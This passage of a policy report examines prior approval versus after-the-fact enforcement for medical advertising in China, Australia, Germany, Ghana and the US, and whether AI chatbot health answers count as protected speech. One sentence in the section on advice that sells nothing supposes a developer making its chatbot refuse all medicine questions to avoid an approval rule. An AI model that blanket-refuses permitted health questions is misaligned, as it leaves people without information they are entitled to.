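These sellers combined older methods by selling food as medicine, inventing an endorser and publishing on social media, where no official had to approve anything. The tools also let a seller cheaply make a hundred versions of a video, each with a different face and script, so taking one down has little effect on the others. Sellers in China can spread the versions through networks of rented personal accounts, a practice officials call matrix advertising.

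On 20 April 2026, SAMR announced a six-month campaign that prioritises AI-generated and matrix advertising. Platforms must label AI-generated advertisements and block illegal content themselves, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued notice on key tasks* (2026). In a separate campaign that began in March, regulators may treat an AI persona that recommends a product without disclosure as false advertising, according to DLA Piper's *China Launches Six Month Enforcement Campaign Targeting Advertising Cautionary Statements* (2026). The internet regulator had earlier reported action against more than 11,000 accounts that impersonated others, according to Jiang's *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* (2025).

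A label helps viewers when an honest advertiser uses an AI presenter. A seller who invents a doctor and skips approval is unlikely to label the video voluntarily, so platforms have to recognise it themselves. If they do, they could also check whether the product has an approval number, which would catch the false claim whether or not the presenter was AI-generated.

Courts can also hold the makers of AI writing tools responsible. Two companies in Hangzhou ran a tool that produced fake personal recommendations for users to post on a social media platform. A court ruled this unfair competition and ordered the companies to stop the service and pay 100,000 yuan in damages, according to the OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026). A commentator in the Hangzhou municipal government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) called on platforms,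 model developers and AI service providers to build a joint system of control.

The ruling resembles the penalty for Weizan, since the companies and the platform had both supplied the means for someone else's false promotion. It may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which has many honest uses and whose provider may not know what a customer will do with the text. A provider could refuse to write a doctor's endorsement of a diet pill, but a user could claim it was dialogue for a film. A seller could also download an open-weight model and produce the endorsement without a provider.

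## Does prior approval work better than punishment afterwards?

Advertisers evade prior approval, but they also get away with false claims in countries where nobody checks in advance. To choose between the two methods, a government needs to know how much harm each prevents and what each costs. Economists have a fairly clear theory of this choice, but the direct evidence from medical advertising is limited.

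### When to regulate in advance

The economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of controlling accidents in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). Under liability, people who cause harm pay for it afterwards if the victim sues. Under regulation, people must meet a safety standard before they act. Shavell argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether a victim is likely to sue, and what each method costs to run. For drug advertising, some of these factors favor regulation and others favor liability.

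A company usually knows its product better than an official does, so it can judge how carefully to check each advertisement. This favours liability over prior approval. Medicines are an exception, because an official with the approved label can check a claim about as well as the company can. Supplements have no such label, and a label doesn't help an official judge how viewers will understand a film.

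The threat of a large court award should make Eli Lilly careful, because the company could pay it. The same threat should do less to deter a livestream seller with a rented account and a small stock of pills, who can lose little more than the stock.

**Likelihood of a lawsuit.** This condition most clearly favours regulation. Buyers often can't tell that a pill was useless, and those who find out have lost only the price of a packet. A patient injured by a drug would have to show that the advertisement led to the injury, which is harder if a doctor prescribed the drug.

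**Administrative cost.** Courts deal only with cases that somebody brings, while an approving authority handles every application. Most applications in Shanghai were for devices such as thermometers, and few of those advertisements were likely to hurt anybody.

Unlike Shavell's liability, review after publication allows the FDA to object to an advertisement, or a German competitor to sue over it, before anyone has been hurt. It therefore matters less that injuries are hard to trace, but the method depends on an official or competitor noticing the advertisement and acting in time. The GAO's findings on the FDA's late letters suggest that this often doesn't happen.

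### Shavell's model with numbers

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put the argument into mathematics. A company spends x on care, such as checking its claims. The probability of causing harm, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The best x for society minimizes x + p(x)h, where h is the cost of the harm if it occurs. At that point, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar.

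Under liability, the company expects to pay for only part of that harm. If victims sue with probability q and the company owns assets worth y, it minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. It spends too little on care whenever some victims don't sue or the harm exceeds its assets.

A regulator can't observe how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard that suits the average. Safe companies then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little.

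Some invented numbers show how these faults compare. Suppose p(x) is 1/(1 + x), with x in thousands of dollars, and every company can pay in full. Half of all advertisements could cause $4,000 of harm, and the other half $196,000. One victim in four sues.

| Method | Care for a mild risk | Care for a serious risk | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $1,000 | $13,000 | $15,000 |
| Liability only | $0 | $6,000 | $19,000 |
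| One standard for all | $9,000 | $9,000 | $19,000 |
| Low standard plus liability | $1,000 | $6,000 | $18,500 |

With these numbers, liability and regulation are equally good. Regulation would be better if fewer than one victim in four sued, and liability would be better if more did. A low compulsory standard combined with liability works better than either alone. Shavell found more generally that using both is usually best, and that the standard can then be lower than under regulation alone. The exception is when liability is so weak that it makes nobody more careful.

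Shavell also considered the case where the regulator understands a risk and the companies don't. A medicines agency that collects reports from many hospitals may learn that a drug damages the liver before the sellers of similar drugs do. A rule set in advance can then correct companies that underestimate the danger.

An AI system's answers vary much more in risk than advertisements for one cream do, so a single standard is more wasteful for AI. But the answers reach people in private conversations, where harm is harder to trace, which makes liability weaker.

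### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer can approve a false claim or block a true one. When a reviewer blocks a true claim, the company notices at once and in China can go to court, but the patients who would have learned about the treatment never find out what they missed.

A false approval is more likely to be noticed when the product is dangerous. If a drug injures people, doctors and journalists may trace the injuries back to the advertising, and the official who approved it will have to answer for it. That gives officials a reason to be too cautious. If a cough syrup is useless but harmless, buyers get better anyway and credit the syrup, so the official hears mainly from the company, which wants approval. Hongmao Medicinal Liquor's repeated approvals in Inner Mongolia fit this pattern, though local loyalty may also explain them.

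When a regulator reviews an advertisement after publication, it can draw on more evidence, because rivals, doctors and critics have already seen the advertisement. But a false advertisement runs until somebody stops it. Prior approval makes every honest advertiser wait for a decision, even when the reviewer makes no mistakes.

Courts also make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argued that unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from useful activity. If a regulator gathers information in advance and sets a standard, companies that meet it can act with less fear of being sued. Schwartzstein and Shleifer concluded that compliance should sometimes protect a company from liability completely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. An advertiser with an approval number would value that protection, which could encourage truthful advertising.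 But full protection would leave the victims of a mistaken approval with nobody to sue.

### Australia ends approval

Australia once required prior approval for many medicine advertisements and then dropped the requirement, so it is a promising place to look for evidence. The old system had large gaps. HSF Kramer's *Regulatory reform to the advertising of medicines and medical devices* (2016), a law firm's briefing, explains that it covered non-prescription medicines and "complementary medicines" (supplements and herbal products). Companies needed approval for advertisements in print, on radio and on free-to-air television, but not on the internet, on pay-television or in leaflets. Advertisements for medical devices needed no approval, whatever the device's risk. A company that used several media could have to apply to more than one industry body.

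The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the country's medicines regulator, first proposed to close the gaps by keeping approval and extending it to devices, pay-television and the internet (*Advertising regulatory framework*, 2012). It acknowledged that approving every advertisement would take significant extra resources because there was so much internet advertising. It also warned that any replacement would be expensive too, since it would need thorough monitoring and penalties large enough to deter breaches.

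In 2015, an expert panel recommended ending prior approval, and the Australian Government (2016) agreed. The government said this change could remove unnecessary complexity and reduce the burden on companies. It called stronger enforcement powers and better training for companies "critical" to managing the concerns of consumers and health professionals. According to HSF Kramer, the government then proposed civil penalties of up to A$9 million for companies. CMA, the supplement industry's trade body, wrote in its *Technical Alerts* (2022) that its members had long sought the end of approval.

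The TGA confirms that Australia stopped requiring prior approval of whole advertisements on 1 July 2020. Advertisers must still get permission before they refer to a serious disease in advertising to consumers.

### Before and after 2020

The best picture of advertising under the old system comes from Vickers (2020), *Complementary medicines advertising policy Part I*, which analysed 19 years of decisions by the panel that handled complaints about advertising for medicines and devices. Between July 2014 and June 2018, the panel found an average of 763 breaches of individual rules in the advertising code per year. These breaches came from 454 upheld complaints over the four years, an average of nearly seven per case. The panel judged the advertising misleading in 86% of those cases. In 47%, the advertiser claimed to treat a serious disease, although the TGA had said the purpose of prior approval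 was to prevent such claims.

The TGA also checked an average of 289 listed products a year, mostly supplements and herbal products, and found that 77% broke the rules, usually because the company could not support its claims. The share among all listed products may be lower, because the TGA targets some of its checks. Vickers blamed weak enforcement and considered the law adequate. The panel could not enforce its decisions and referred 755 complaints to the TGA, but Vickers found published outcomes for only 66. Harvey, Hall and Moutafis's *TGA Consultation*, a 2016 submission by critics of the system, likewise praised the code but called the complaint system overloaded and short of resources.

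Many of the offending advertisements had probably never needed prior approval, so these numbers do not prove that it failed. Vitamania's *Vitamin Supplement Regulation in Australia*, a page on a film's website and so a weak source, reports that internet and social media advertisements drew around 70% of complaints, and that most complaints concerned advertisements without formal approval. If that is right, the record shows that the system covered too little, and it provides little evidence about the advertisements that officials had cleared.

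Sinclair (2020), in *Review of the Therapeutic Goods Advertising Framework*, judged that the wider reforms were moving in the right direction and the new advertising code was clearer. But the review expressly excluded the decision to end prior approval, and Sinclair finished it in June 2020, just before the change. Vickers's figures stop in 2018. Neither work can therefore show whether advertising got better or worse without approval.

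A researcher could test this by comparing television, radio and print, which lost compulsory approval in July 2020, with the internet, which never had it. If violations then rose more on television than online, approval had probably been preventing some of them. The pandemic would complicate the test because it had changed how the TGA enforced its rules. Some television advertisements may also still have been checked in advance. Mumbrella's *Clear Ads launches Therapeutic Goods Review Service* reports that the commercial broadcasters' compliance service started its own review of these advertisements as the compulsory one ended.

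### Audits of published advertisements

Germany polices most medicine advertising after publication. In *Drug advertisements in daily newspapers* (2025), Wafai and Seifert checked all 181 medical advertisements that the main Hannover newspaper printed in 2021 against lists of compulsory information and banned content. They found that 39% lacked the sentence telling readers to consult the package leaflet and a doctor or pharmacist.

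Keuper and Seifert's *Drug advertising in the German free-of-charge health magazine Apotheken Umschau (Pharmacy review)* (2023) covers a magazine that pharmacies give away. Kuschel and Seifert's *Advertisements for prescription-free drugs and dietary supplements in the Deutsche Apotheker Zeitung* (2024) covers a pharmacists' journal, and Barlage and Seifert's *Insufficient compliance of the German Therapeutic Products Advertising Act in product catalogues* (2024) covers two online pharmacies.

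An older American audit, *Adherence of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals to FDA Guidelines* (Korenstein, Keyhani and colleagues, 2011), assessed prescription drug advertisements aimed at doctors against 21 features that the FDA treats as misleading. At least two investigators assessed each advertisement, and they tended to be lenient in doubtful cases.

| Where the advertisements appeared | Sample | Result |
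|---|---|---|
| Hannover newspaper, 2021 | 181 advertisements | Compulsory information present in 52% of checks, banned content absent in 69% |
| German pharmacy magazine, 2020–21 | 123 products | 38% of checks passed, 14% failed, 48% unclear |
| German pharmacists' journal, 2021 | 167 advertisements | 16% of checks failed |
| German online pharmacies, 2023 | 143 and 102 medicines | 75% and 64% of compulsory information given |
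| US medical journals, November 2008 | 83 advertisements | 18% complied fully, 49% broke at least one guideline, 33% unclear |

The newspaper result probably makes German advertising look worse than it is. Wafai and Seifert included 34 advertisements for food supplements, but Barlage and Seifert, who left out products other than medicines, explain that the section on compulsory information applies only to medicines. Wafai and Seifert also noted that 97% of the advertisements gave no contraindications, but Barlage and Seifert do not list contraindications among the requirements for advertising to the public. Wafai and Seifert give inconsistent figures for promises of a cure, with 80% in one passage and 6% in another.

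Violation rates also depend heavily on how an auditor counts. Wafai and Seifert cite a 1999 German study of 861 advertisements that found more than 80% did not meet the law's provisions, far above the 14% and 16% in the table. Such different results could describe similar advertising, because an advertisement that faces ten separate checks and fails each one 15% of the time has about an 80% chance of failing at least one. The American auditors used the stricter method, counting an advertisement as non-compliant if it broke any guideline, and the advertisements they judged non-compliant broke only 1.4 guidelines on average.

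Some of those breaches would be hard to catch by comparing text with a label. One advertisement for a drug against advanced lung cancer showed a healthy-looking man apparently windsurfing on the open sea. Korenstein and colleagues also noted that an advertisement with no specific claims, no safety figures and no verifiable references would comply fully, so a high pass rate doesn't mean doctors are learning anything useful.

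### Approval in Ghana

Ghana requires companies to get approval for medicine advertisements. In 2016, companies submitted 217 advertisements to the country's Food and Drugs Authority, which approved 169 (78%) and deferred the other 48 because the scripts were incomplete. These figures come from the authority's annual report, as cited in *Assessing national governance of medicine promotion* (McLean, Kohler and Edwards, 2019).

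Its monitors also found 35 unauthorised advertisements. They issued 15 cautions and two sanctions and reported 18 cases to the police. The authority caught roughly one unauthorised advertisement for every five it approved. More probably went undetected, because monitors cannot see everything. McLean and colleagues could not establish whether the authority searches actively or waits for reports.

The Ghanaian figures do not show whether the approved advertisements were truthful. The application form did not ask for the medicine's main use, so a reviewer who relied on the form alone could not have checked the most important claim. The authority deferred advertisements for missing material, which is different from catching a false statement.

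### How far the figures can be compared

The Ghanaian and Shanghai figures cover advertisements that companies sent to officials, while the German and American audits cover advertisements that readers saw. The 29% refusal rate in Shanghai is therefore not comparable with the 16% failure rate in the German pharmacists' journal. The products differ too. Homeopathic remedies made up 85 of the 181 advertisements in the Hannover newspaper, and drugs for cancer and blood diseases made up about half of the American sample.

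Unapproved advertising also distorts the comparison. Auditors in China would overrate the system if they looked only at advertisements with approval numbers, because they would miss the private livestream rooms, and underrate it if they counted only the cases that regulators publicise. Governments also tend to adopt prior approval in response to trouble, as France did for advertising to doctors after the Mediator scandal, so a country with strict rules may have started with worse advertising.

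A fairer study would compare advertisements for the same kinds of non-prescription medicine from newspapers in Paris, Milan and Hannover in the same month. Auditors who did not know which country an advertisement came from would apply one checklist to translated copies. The study would still miss advertisements that companies never ran because they expected a refusal.

### The strength of each case

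The strongest case for prior approval is theoretical. It suits cases where the medicine has an approved label, the seller could not pay for the harm, and the buyer could not detect it. Shanghai's refusals add some direct evidence, but counting them overstates the benefit, because some applicants would have corrected their claims themselves without an official check.

The stronger arguments for punishment afterwards are that it applies to every medium and doesn't make honest companies wait for approval. The American, Australian and German evidence suggests that in practice it leaves many faults uncorrected. Vickers attributes this to weak enforcement, which suggests stricter enforcement as a remedy instead of prior approval. The FDA's burst of letters in late 2025 shows that an agency can enforce the same law much more strictly, but it is too early to tell how much that improved the advertisements.

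For low-risk products such as thermometers, the evidence doesn't justify the expense of checking every advertisement. The case for prior approval is stronger for claims about serious diseases, because a mistake can lead someone to miss effective treatment and there are few enough of these claims for a regulator to read. Australia's current rules, which require approval for those claims and rely on penalties for the rest, are close to the combination that Shavell's model supports.

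## When may the law require speech to be approved before publication?

A government that thinks prior approval prevents harm may still be unable to require it. In the United States, the First Amendment to the Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Judges are especially wary of prior restraint, which means official restrictions that stop speech before it reaches the public. Congress has barred the FDA from requiring prior approval of most drug advertisements. It could repeal that bar, but it could not remove the constitutional limits by ordinary legislation.

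### Why American courts distrust censors

The Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is the leading case on licensing speech. A Baltimore theatre owner showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have licensed the film, but its courts still convicted the owner for not submitting it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

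The Court did not rule out requiring films to be submitted before they are shown, but it said that any system of prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". Its reasons also apply to officials who approve advertising. A prosecutor has to go to court and prove a case, whereas under a licensing system the exhibitor has to act first. Because their job is to censor, censors may care less about free expression than judges do. If an appeal is slow or expensive, the censor's decision is final in practice, because few exhibitors will pay for a long lawsuit over one film. In the only reported Maryland case with known dates, the first ruling took four months and the exhibitor's final victory took six. The state's highest court had overruled the censorship board in every reported case.

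The Court therefore allowed compulsory submission only with three safeguards:

- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period the censor must either grant a licence or go to court, and until the court rules any restraint may only preserve the status quo.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Two of the nine justices wanted to bar film censorship entirely, even with prompt review. The safeguards the Court required nearly ended it anyway. According to the Free Speech Center's *Freedman v. Maryland*, all but one of the remaining censoring states stopped within two years. Maryland rewrote its statute and continued censoring films until 1981.

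China's procedure for medical advertisements would fail this test despite its short deadline, because the company, rather than the regulator, has to sue, and the advertisement stays off the air in the meantime.

### The four steps for advertising

American courts give advertising less protection than films. The test comes from the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York's utility regulator had banned electricity companies from promoting the use of electricity during the fuel shortage of 1973 and kept the ban after the shortage eased. The Court asked four questions:

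1. Does the advertisement concern a lawful activity, and is it free of misleading content? If not, the government may ban it. Nobody said that the electricity advertisements were inaccurate.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it? New York had two, saving energy and keeping electricity rates fair.
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest? The ban did help to save energy, since the company would hardly have fought it unless advertising raised sales. The Court found the link to fair rates too speculative.
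4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary? The ban failed here. It also stopped the company from advertising heat pumps and other equipment that might save energy, and the regulator had not shown that a milder rule would be inadequate.

The Court gave two reasons for the weaker protection. Sellers know their products well and can check their own claims. Advertising is also hard to discourage, because a company that profits from it won't stop just because a rule is a little too broad.

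*Central Hudson* involved a ban, so the justices did not have to decide whether a regulator may insist on seeing advertisements first. In a footnote, the Court suggested that New York might consider previewing campaigns. It said advertising is so sturdy that the usual doctrine on prior restraint "may not apply to it", and cited *Freedman* to show that advance screening can be lawful with proper safeguards. The Court left unclear whether an approval system for advertising needs all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, some or none.

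### Eighteen months, but not forever

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, came closest to answering this question in *Nutritional Health Alliance v. Shalala* (1998). An association of supplement makers, retailers and consumers challenged the rule that the FDA must authorise a health claim before it appears on a supplement label. When it sued, the FDA had no deadline for a final decision. The trial judge objected to the lack of a deadline, the FDA set a timetable, and Congress then set a limit of 540 days from the petition.

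The government argued that the doctrine of prior restraint has no separate role in advertising cases. Its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, filed when the association asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, noted that the justices had already spoken favourably of requiring lawyers to file letters to potential clients in advance. The Second Circuit had thought the government's argument went too far, but it upheld the 540-day review period. It reasoned that the claims were purely commercial and concerned health, that consumers needed protection before any harm occurred, and that the FDA's standard, "significant scientific agreement" among experts, was definite enough to limit the agency's discretion.

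This is much less demanding of the government than *Freedman*. The FDA did not have to go to court or prove a claim false, and it could take about a year and a half. The court agreed, though, that an approval scheme with no final deadline would be unconstitutional. The EU's suspended evaluation of plant claims, now in its seventeenth year, would almost certainly fail on that ground. The American deadline is weak, however, because an agency that misses it only has to tell Congress why.

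The judges did not decide whether the FDA's standard kept true claims off labels, because the association had not named a claim it wanted to make.

### Pearson and the disclaimer

Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, who sold supplements, wanted to make four specific health claims. One was "Consumption of fiber may reduce the risk of colorectal cancer", and the others concerned antioxidant vitamins, omega-3 fatty acids and folic acid. The FDA refused all four for lack of scientific agreement. It also refused to let sellers add a disclaimer about weak evidence, because it doubted that shoppers could tell preliminary claims from settled ones.

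In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the FDA. The court accepted that the agency had a substantial interest in preventing fraud, but held that its refusals failed the fourth step because a disclaimer might have corrected any false impression without suppressing the claim. Schroeder (2000), in the law journal note *First Amendment*, summarizes the ruling as barring the FDA from prohibiting an unsubstantiated claim if a disclaimer could make it truthful. The agency could still ban a claim when the evidence against it outweighed the evidence for it.

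The government asked for a rehearing, with the new argument that because the FDA could treat a supplement with a disease claim as an unapproved drug and keep it off the market, it could take the milder step of forbidding the claim. The D.C. Circuit refused the rehearing in April 1999. Judge Laurence Silberman, who had written the decision, doubted that the power to restrict a product includes the power to restrict speech about it, but thought the government had raised the point too late for a ruling. He also stressed that the government had never called Pearson and Shaw's supplements dangerous. A regulator with evidence of physical harm would have a stronger case.

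The consumer group CSPI later praised the FDA for rejecting a folic acid claim, even though the sellers had offered to print a disclaimer that the FDA considered the evidence inconclusive. The group thinks such disclaimers confuse buyers.

### Western States and compounded drugs

In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court applied the same four steps to compounded drugs. A 1997 law let pharmacies sell compounded drugs without FDA approval as long as they did not advertise particular ones. The government reasonably argued that a pharmacist who mixes a medicine for one allergic child cannot run clinical trials, but that a pharmacy that advertises nationally starts to resemble a manufacturer selling untested drugs.

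The Court struck down the advertising ban by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, accepted that the government's interest was important and that the ban might serve it. But she said Congress could have prevented mass production without restricting speech, for example by capping the quantities a pharmacy makes or banning the use of commercial-scale equipment. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, feared that advertising would lead patients to ask for untested drugs they didn't need and that doctors would give in. Surveys cited in the GAO's 2006 review suggest that this happens with approved drugs at least sometimes.

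Telehealth companies may therefore advertise compounded weight-loss injections today. In its March 2026 warning letters, the FDA objected to misleading claims, not to the advertising itself.

### Europe and China

European judges ask similar questions but give governments more discretion. EU law expressly permits member states to vet medicine advertising in advance. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991) that the European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid prior restraints as such, but that they call for the most careful scrutiny.

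The EU's court considered facts similar to those of *Pearson* in *Neptune Distribution* (2015). A French company wanted to describe its mineral water as low in salt. The court upheld a restriction on that claim even though it might be literally accurate, because the water also contained sodium in another form and buyers could be misled. It did not require the authorities to try a disclaimer first, and it let them act before the science on that form of sodium was settled. An American court would probably have asked for both a disclaimer and better evidence.

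In China, approval of a medical advertisement is an administrative licence, governed by the same general statute as restaurant permits. A company that is refused approval can sue, but it cannot get the approval requirement itself abolished, because Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for violating the constitution's guarantee of free speech.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The American cases so far concern films and labels that a person or company chose to publish. A chatbot writes its answer only when someone asks, and no employee reads it first. In 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered how the First Amendment applies to such answers.

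In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot's developer and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had had long conversations with the chatbot, which played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, and Judge Conway refused on 21 May 2025, according to the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The judge was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", and wrote that the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. Yet the judge also let the developer rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", as the Free Speech Center notes, which is hard to reconcile with the first position. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and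 it doesn't bind other judges.

Critics quickly attacked the ruling. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, called it a mistake, and the free-speech group FIRE argued in a brief that it broke with a long tradition of protecting new media. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman regards strings of words as indisputably speech and thinks the judge should have asked who was speaking. The developer may have avoided claiming the chatbot's words as its own because doing so would have made the company easier to sue for defamation.

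The speaker of a chatbot's answers may be the developer, which trained the model and wrote its standing instructions, so the answers reflect its choices, if only loosely. A clinic that puts its name on the chatbot might be the speaker instead. A user who asks for help with a letter and then sends it is surely the speaker of the letter. Perhaps nobody is the speaker, a possibility Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in a 2024 case about social media when she asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions about hateful posts to an AI tool.

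Whether a person or a machine wrote the text may matter less than it seems for an approval rule, because courts have often recognised a right to receive speech. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood-pressure tablet wants the information, whoever or whatever wrote it. A regulator would therefore be unwise to assume that machine-written text falls outside the First Amendment.

Conway's ruling offers regulators another route. The judge allowed the product liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not the ideas expressed in it. A rule about age checks or emergency features might survive on the same reasoning. Goldman calls the distinction illusory because nobody can describe what is wrong with such an app without describing what it tells people. His objection has some force for health answers, since a chatbot that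 gives the wrong dose is defective because of what it wrote.

### Advice as treatment

States license doctors and let patients sue them for bad advice, even though the advice is speech. A state might argue that a chatbot giving medical advice is also engaged in professional conduct, which the law can regulate even when the regulation incidentally affects speech.

That argument became harder to make on 31 March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of patients under 18. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with clients, sued. Howe's *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* (2026) reports that the justices held, by eight votes to one, that the law discriminated between viewpoints as applied to Chiles. They sent the case back for the lower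 courts to apply strict scrutiny. Under that test, Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains, the government must prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass the test, which is much stricter than the one for advertising.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion rejected the idea that professional speech as such deserves less protection, and criticised "state-imposed orthodoxies in speech", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court rules against Colorado in First Amendment dispute*. Gorsuch described the ruling as limited to laws against treatment that consists only of speech, but critics doubt that it will stay that narrow. Bloomberg Law's commentary *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision dramatically shrinks the power of professions and governments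 to limit what practitioners tell clients. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) also expects it to weaken the defence of other laws on medical practice.

A chatbot's answer consists only of speech, so it falls on the protected side of Gorsuch's line more clearly than most of what a doctor does. A system that adjusted an insulin pump or issued a prescription would fall on the other side. A state could still try to distinguish *Chiles* by arguing that it checks answers for accuracy, regardless of viewpoint. But if officials checked answers against approved labels, they would block an answer saying that a drug helps with a condition missing from its label and allow one saying that it does not. American doctors may legally prescribe drugs for such conditions, often for good reasons, so a judge might well see the rule as favouring one side of a medical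 debate.

### Advice that sells nothing

The government has the most freedom to regulate speech that sells something. In *Central Hudson*, the Supreme Court described commercial speech both as speech that serves only the financial interests of speaker and listener and as speech that proposes a transaction. When a chatbot explains the side effects of an eczema tablet to a user who already takes it, its explanation fits neither description.

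A monthly subscription doesn't turn the answers into advertising, since newspapers and medical handbooks also cost money. Justice John Paul Stevens made this point in the same case, observing that even Shakespeare may have written for money. The Second Circuit noted that the FDA does not control the contents of books and magazines about supplements. It upheld the 540-day wait partly because the claims at issue were "pure commercial" speech.

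The two reasons for giving advertising less protection also fit free advice poorly. A drug company can check a thirty-second advertisement before it runs, while a chatbot's developer cannot check each answer in advance. Advice is also easier to discourage than advertising. A company will not give up advertising its main product, but a developer earns almost nothing from any single answer about ibuprofen, so it might respond to an approval rule by making the chatbot refuse all questions about medicines. But a wrong dose can do as much harm whether or not anyone is selling the drug.

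If a drug company paid for the chatbot to mention its tablet, however, the answer would effectively be an advertisement, and the weaker protection for advertising would probably apply.

### A compulsory approval rule for health answers

If Congress required approval for every AI answer about a medicine, the government's best defense would be the danger of wrong answers. The FDA lost in *Pearson* without claiming that the supplements threatened anyone's health, whereas a wrong answer about a child's dose can injure the child within hours, before a correction or a lawsuit can help. The Second Circuit accepted the need to protect consumers before harm occurs. The medicine's approved label would give officials a definite standard, and Congress could add a short deadline and quick access to a judge, as *Freedman* requires. The government could also argue that a disclaimer is a poor remedy, because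 a frightened parent will follow the answer and ignore the small print.

The argument against the rule is stronger, mainly because of timing. A film distributor can plan around an opening date, and a supplement seller can wait 540 days to print a label, but the parent needs an answer now, so even a one-day wait amounts to a ban. *Freedman*'s safeguards can't fix this, since no court could hold a hearing on each refused answer, and no developer would pay for one. The rule would also block correct answers, and since most of the answers propose no sale, a judge would probably apply strict scrutiny instead of the advertising test. The government would then have to explain why it had not tried milder measures, such as compulsory warnings, liability for injuries, or testing.

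Regulators might instead control the sale of the system without regulating its outputs. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, suggests that checks at the point of sale may be preferable to the FDA's check at marketing because of First Amendment concerns. It also lists as an open question how pre-release rules for AI would survive First Amendment challenges. Silberman's doubt in *Pearson* applies here too, because a government that may keep a product off the market may not necessarily control the product's outputs. A rule limited to sponsored answers about medicines would face far fewer objections, but it would not cover the parent's question about the dose.

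## Which AI answers would fall inside a medical category?

A government that required approval only for medical answers would first have to define them. Advertising law is an awkward source for that definition because China, the EU and the United States all regulate a reply to one person less strictly than a message to the public. A chatbot's answer looks like such a reply, but one system may give similar answers to millions of people.

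### Why conversations escape

In Shanghai, a text about a medicine, device or health food counts as an advertisement only if it markets the product, travels through some medium, addresses an unspecified audience and is voluntary. Shanghai's guidance therefore generally exempts one-to-one messages, telephone selling, selling in online chat groups, and face-to-face selling at trade fairs and lectures. It also exempts product advice that medical staff give to a patient on an online consultation platform. A shop assistant can therefore recommend the antifungal cream to a customer over WeChat without approval, although the maker needs approval for its fifteen-second video.

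China's national guidelines exempt hospitals' online consultations for a similar reason. CMS explains that these consultations are a necessary step in care, which a hospital would have to provide even if it didn't want to attract customers. The European Parliament and Council exempt letters that answer a specific question about a medicine, and let companies enclose non-promotional material.

Under the FDA's 2011 draft guidance, a company may answer an unsolicited question about a use that is not on a drug's label with truthful, balanced and non-promotional information, and the FDA will not treat the reply as evidence that the company promotes that use. The reply should go only to the person who asked, so if the question appears on a public web forum, the company should post its contact details there and answer in private.

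A question is solicited if the company encouraged it. Many chatbots end an answer by suggesting follow-up questions. If the chatbot on a drug company's website suggested "Does it also work for psoriasis?", the company could hardly claim that the user had raised the subject.

These exemptions make sense for human conversation. A pharmacist cannot submit a reply for approval before hearing the question, and one who is wrong about ibuprofen misleads only the customers of one shop. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. An error in the model could reach everyone who asks. The provider can also change all these conversations at once by editing the model's standing instructions, much as an advertiser changes a campaign.

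If a regulator kept the exemption for every one-to-one reply, it would cover paid recommendations as well as ordinary answers. Using reach as the test instead would require the regulator to decide how many people count as an audience, and a clinic's chatbot serving 300 patients would be hard to classify.

### When software is a medical device

An answer that isn't advertising may still come from a regulated medical device. US law defines a device largely by its intended use, which the FDA infers from the maker's advertising and instructions, and from the product's design and distribution. A flat wooden stick of the kind used for ice cream becomes a device if a company sells it for holding down a patient's tongue. Similarly, a company that advertised a chatbot for diagnosing rashes would be selling a device, even if it used the same model as a general chatbot.

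In 2016 Congress took some software out of the definition. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease, as an FDA page on the change explains. Another covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps with medical decisions, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
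- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional, who makes the decision.
- The professional can check the reasons for a recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

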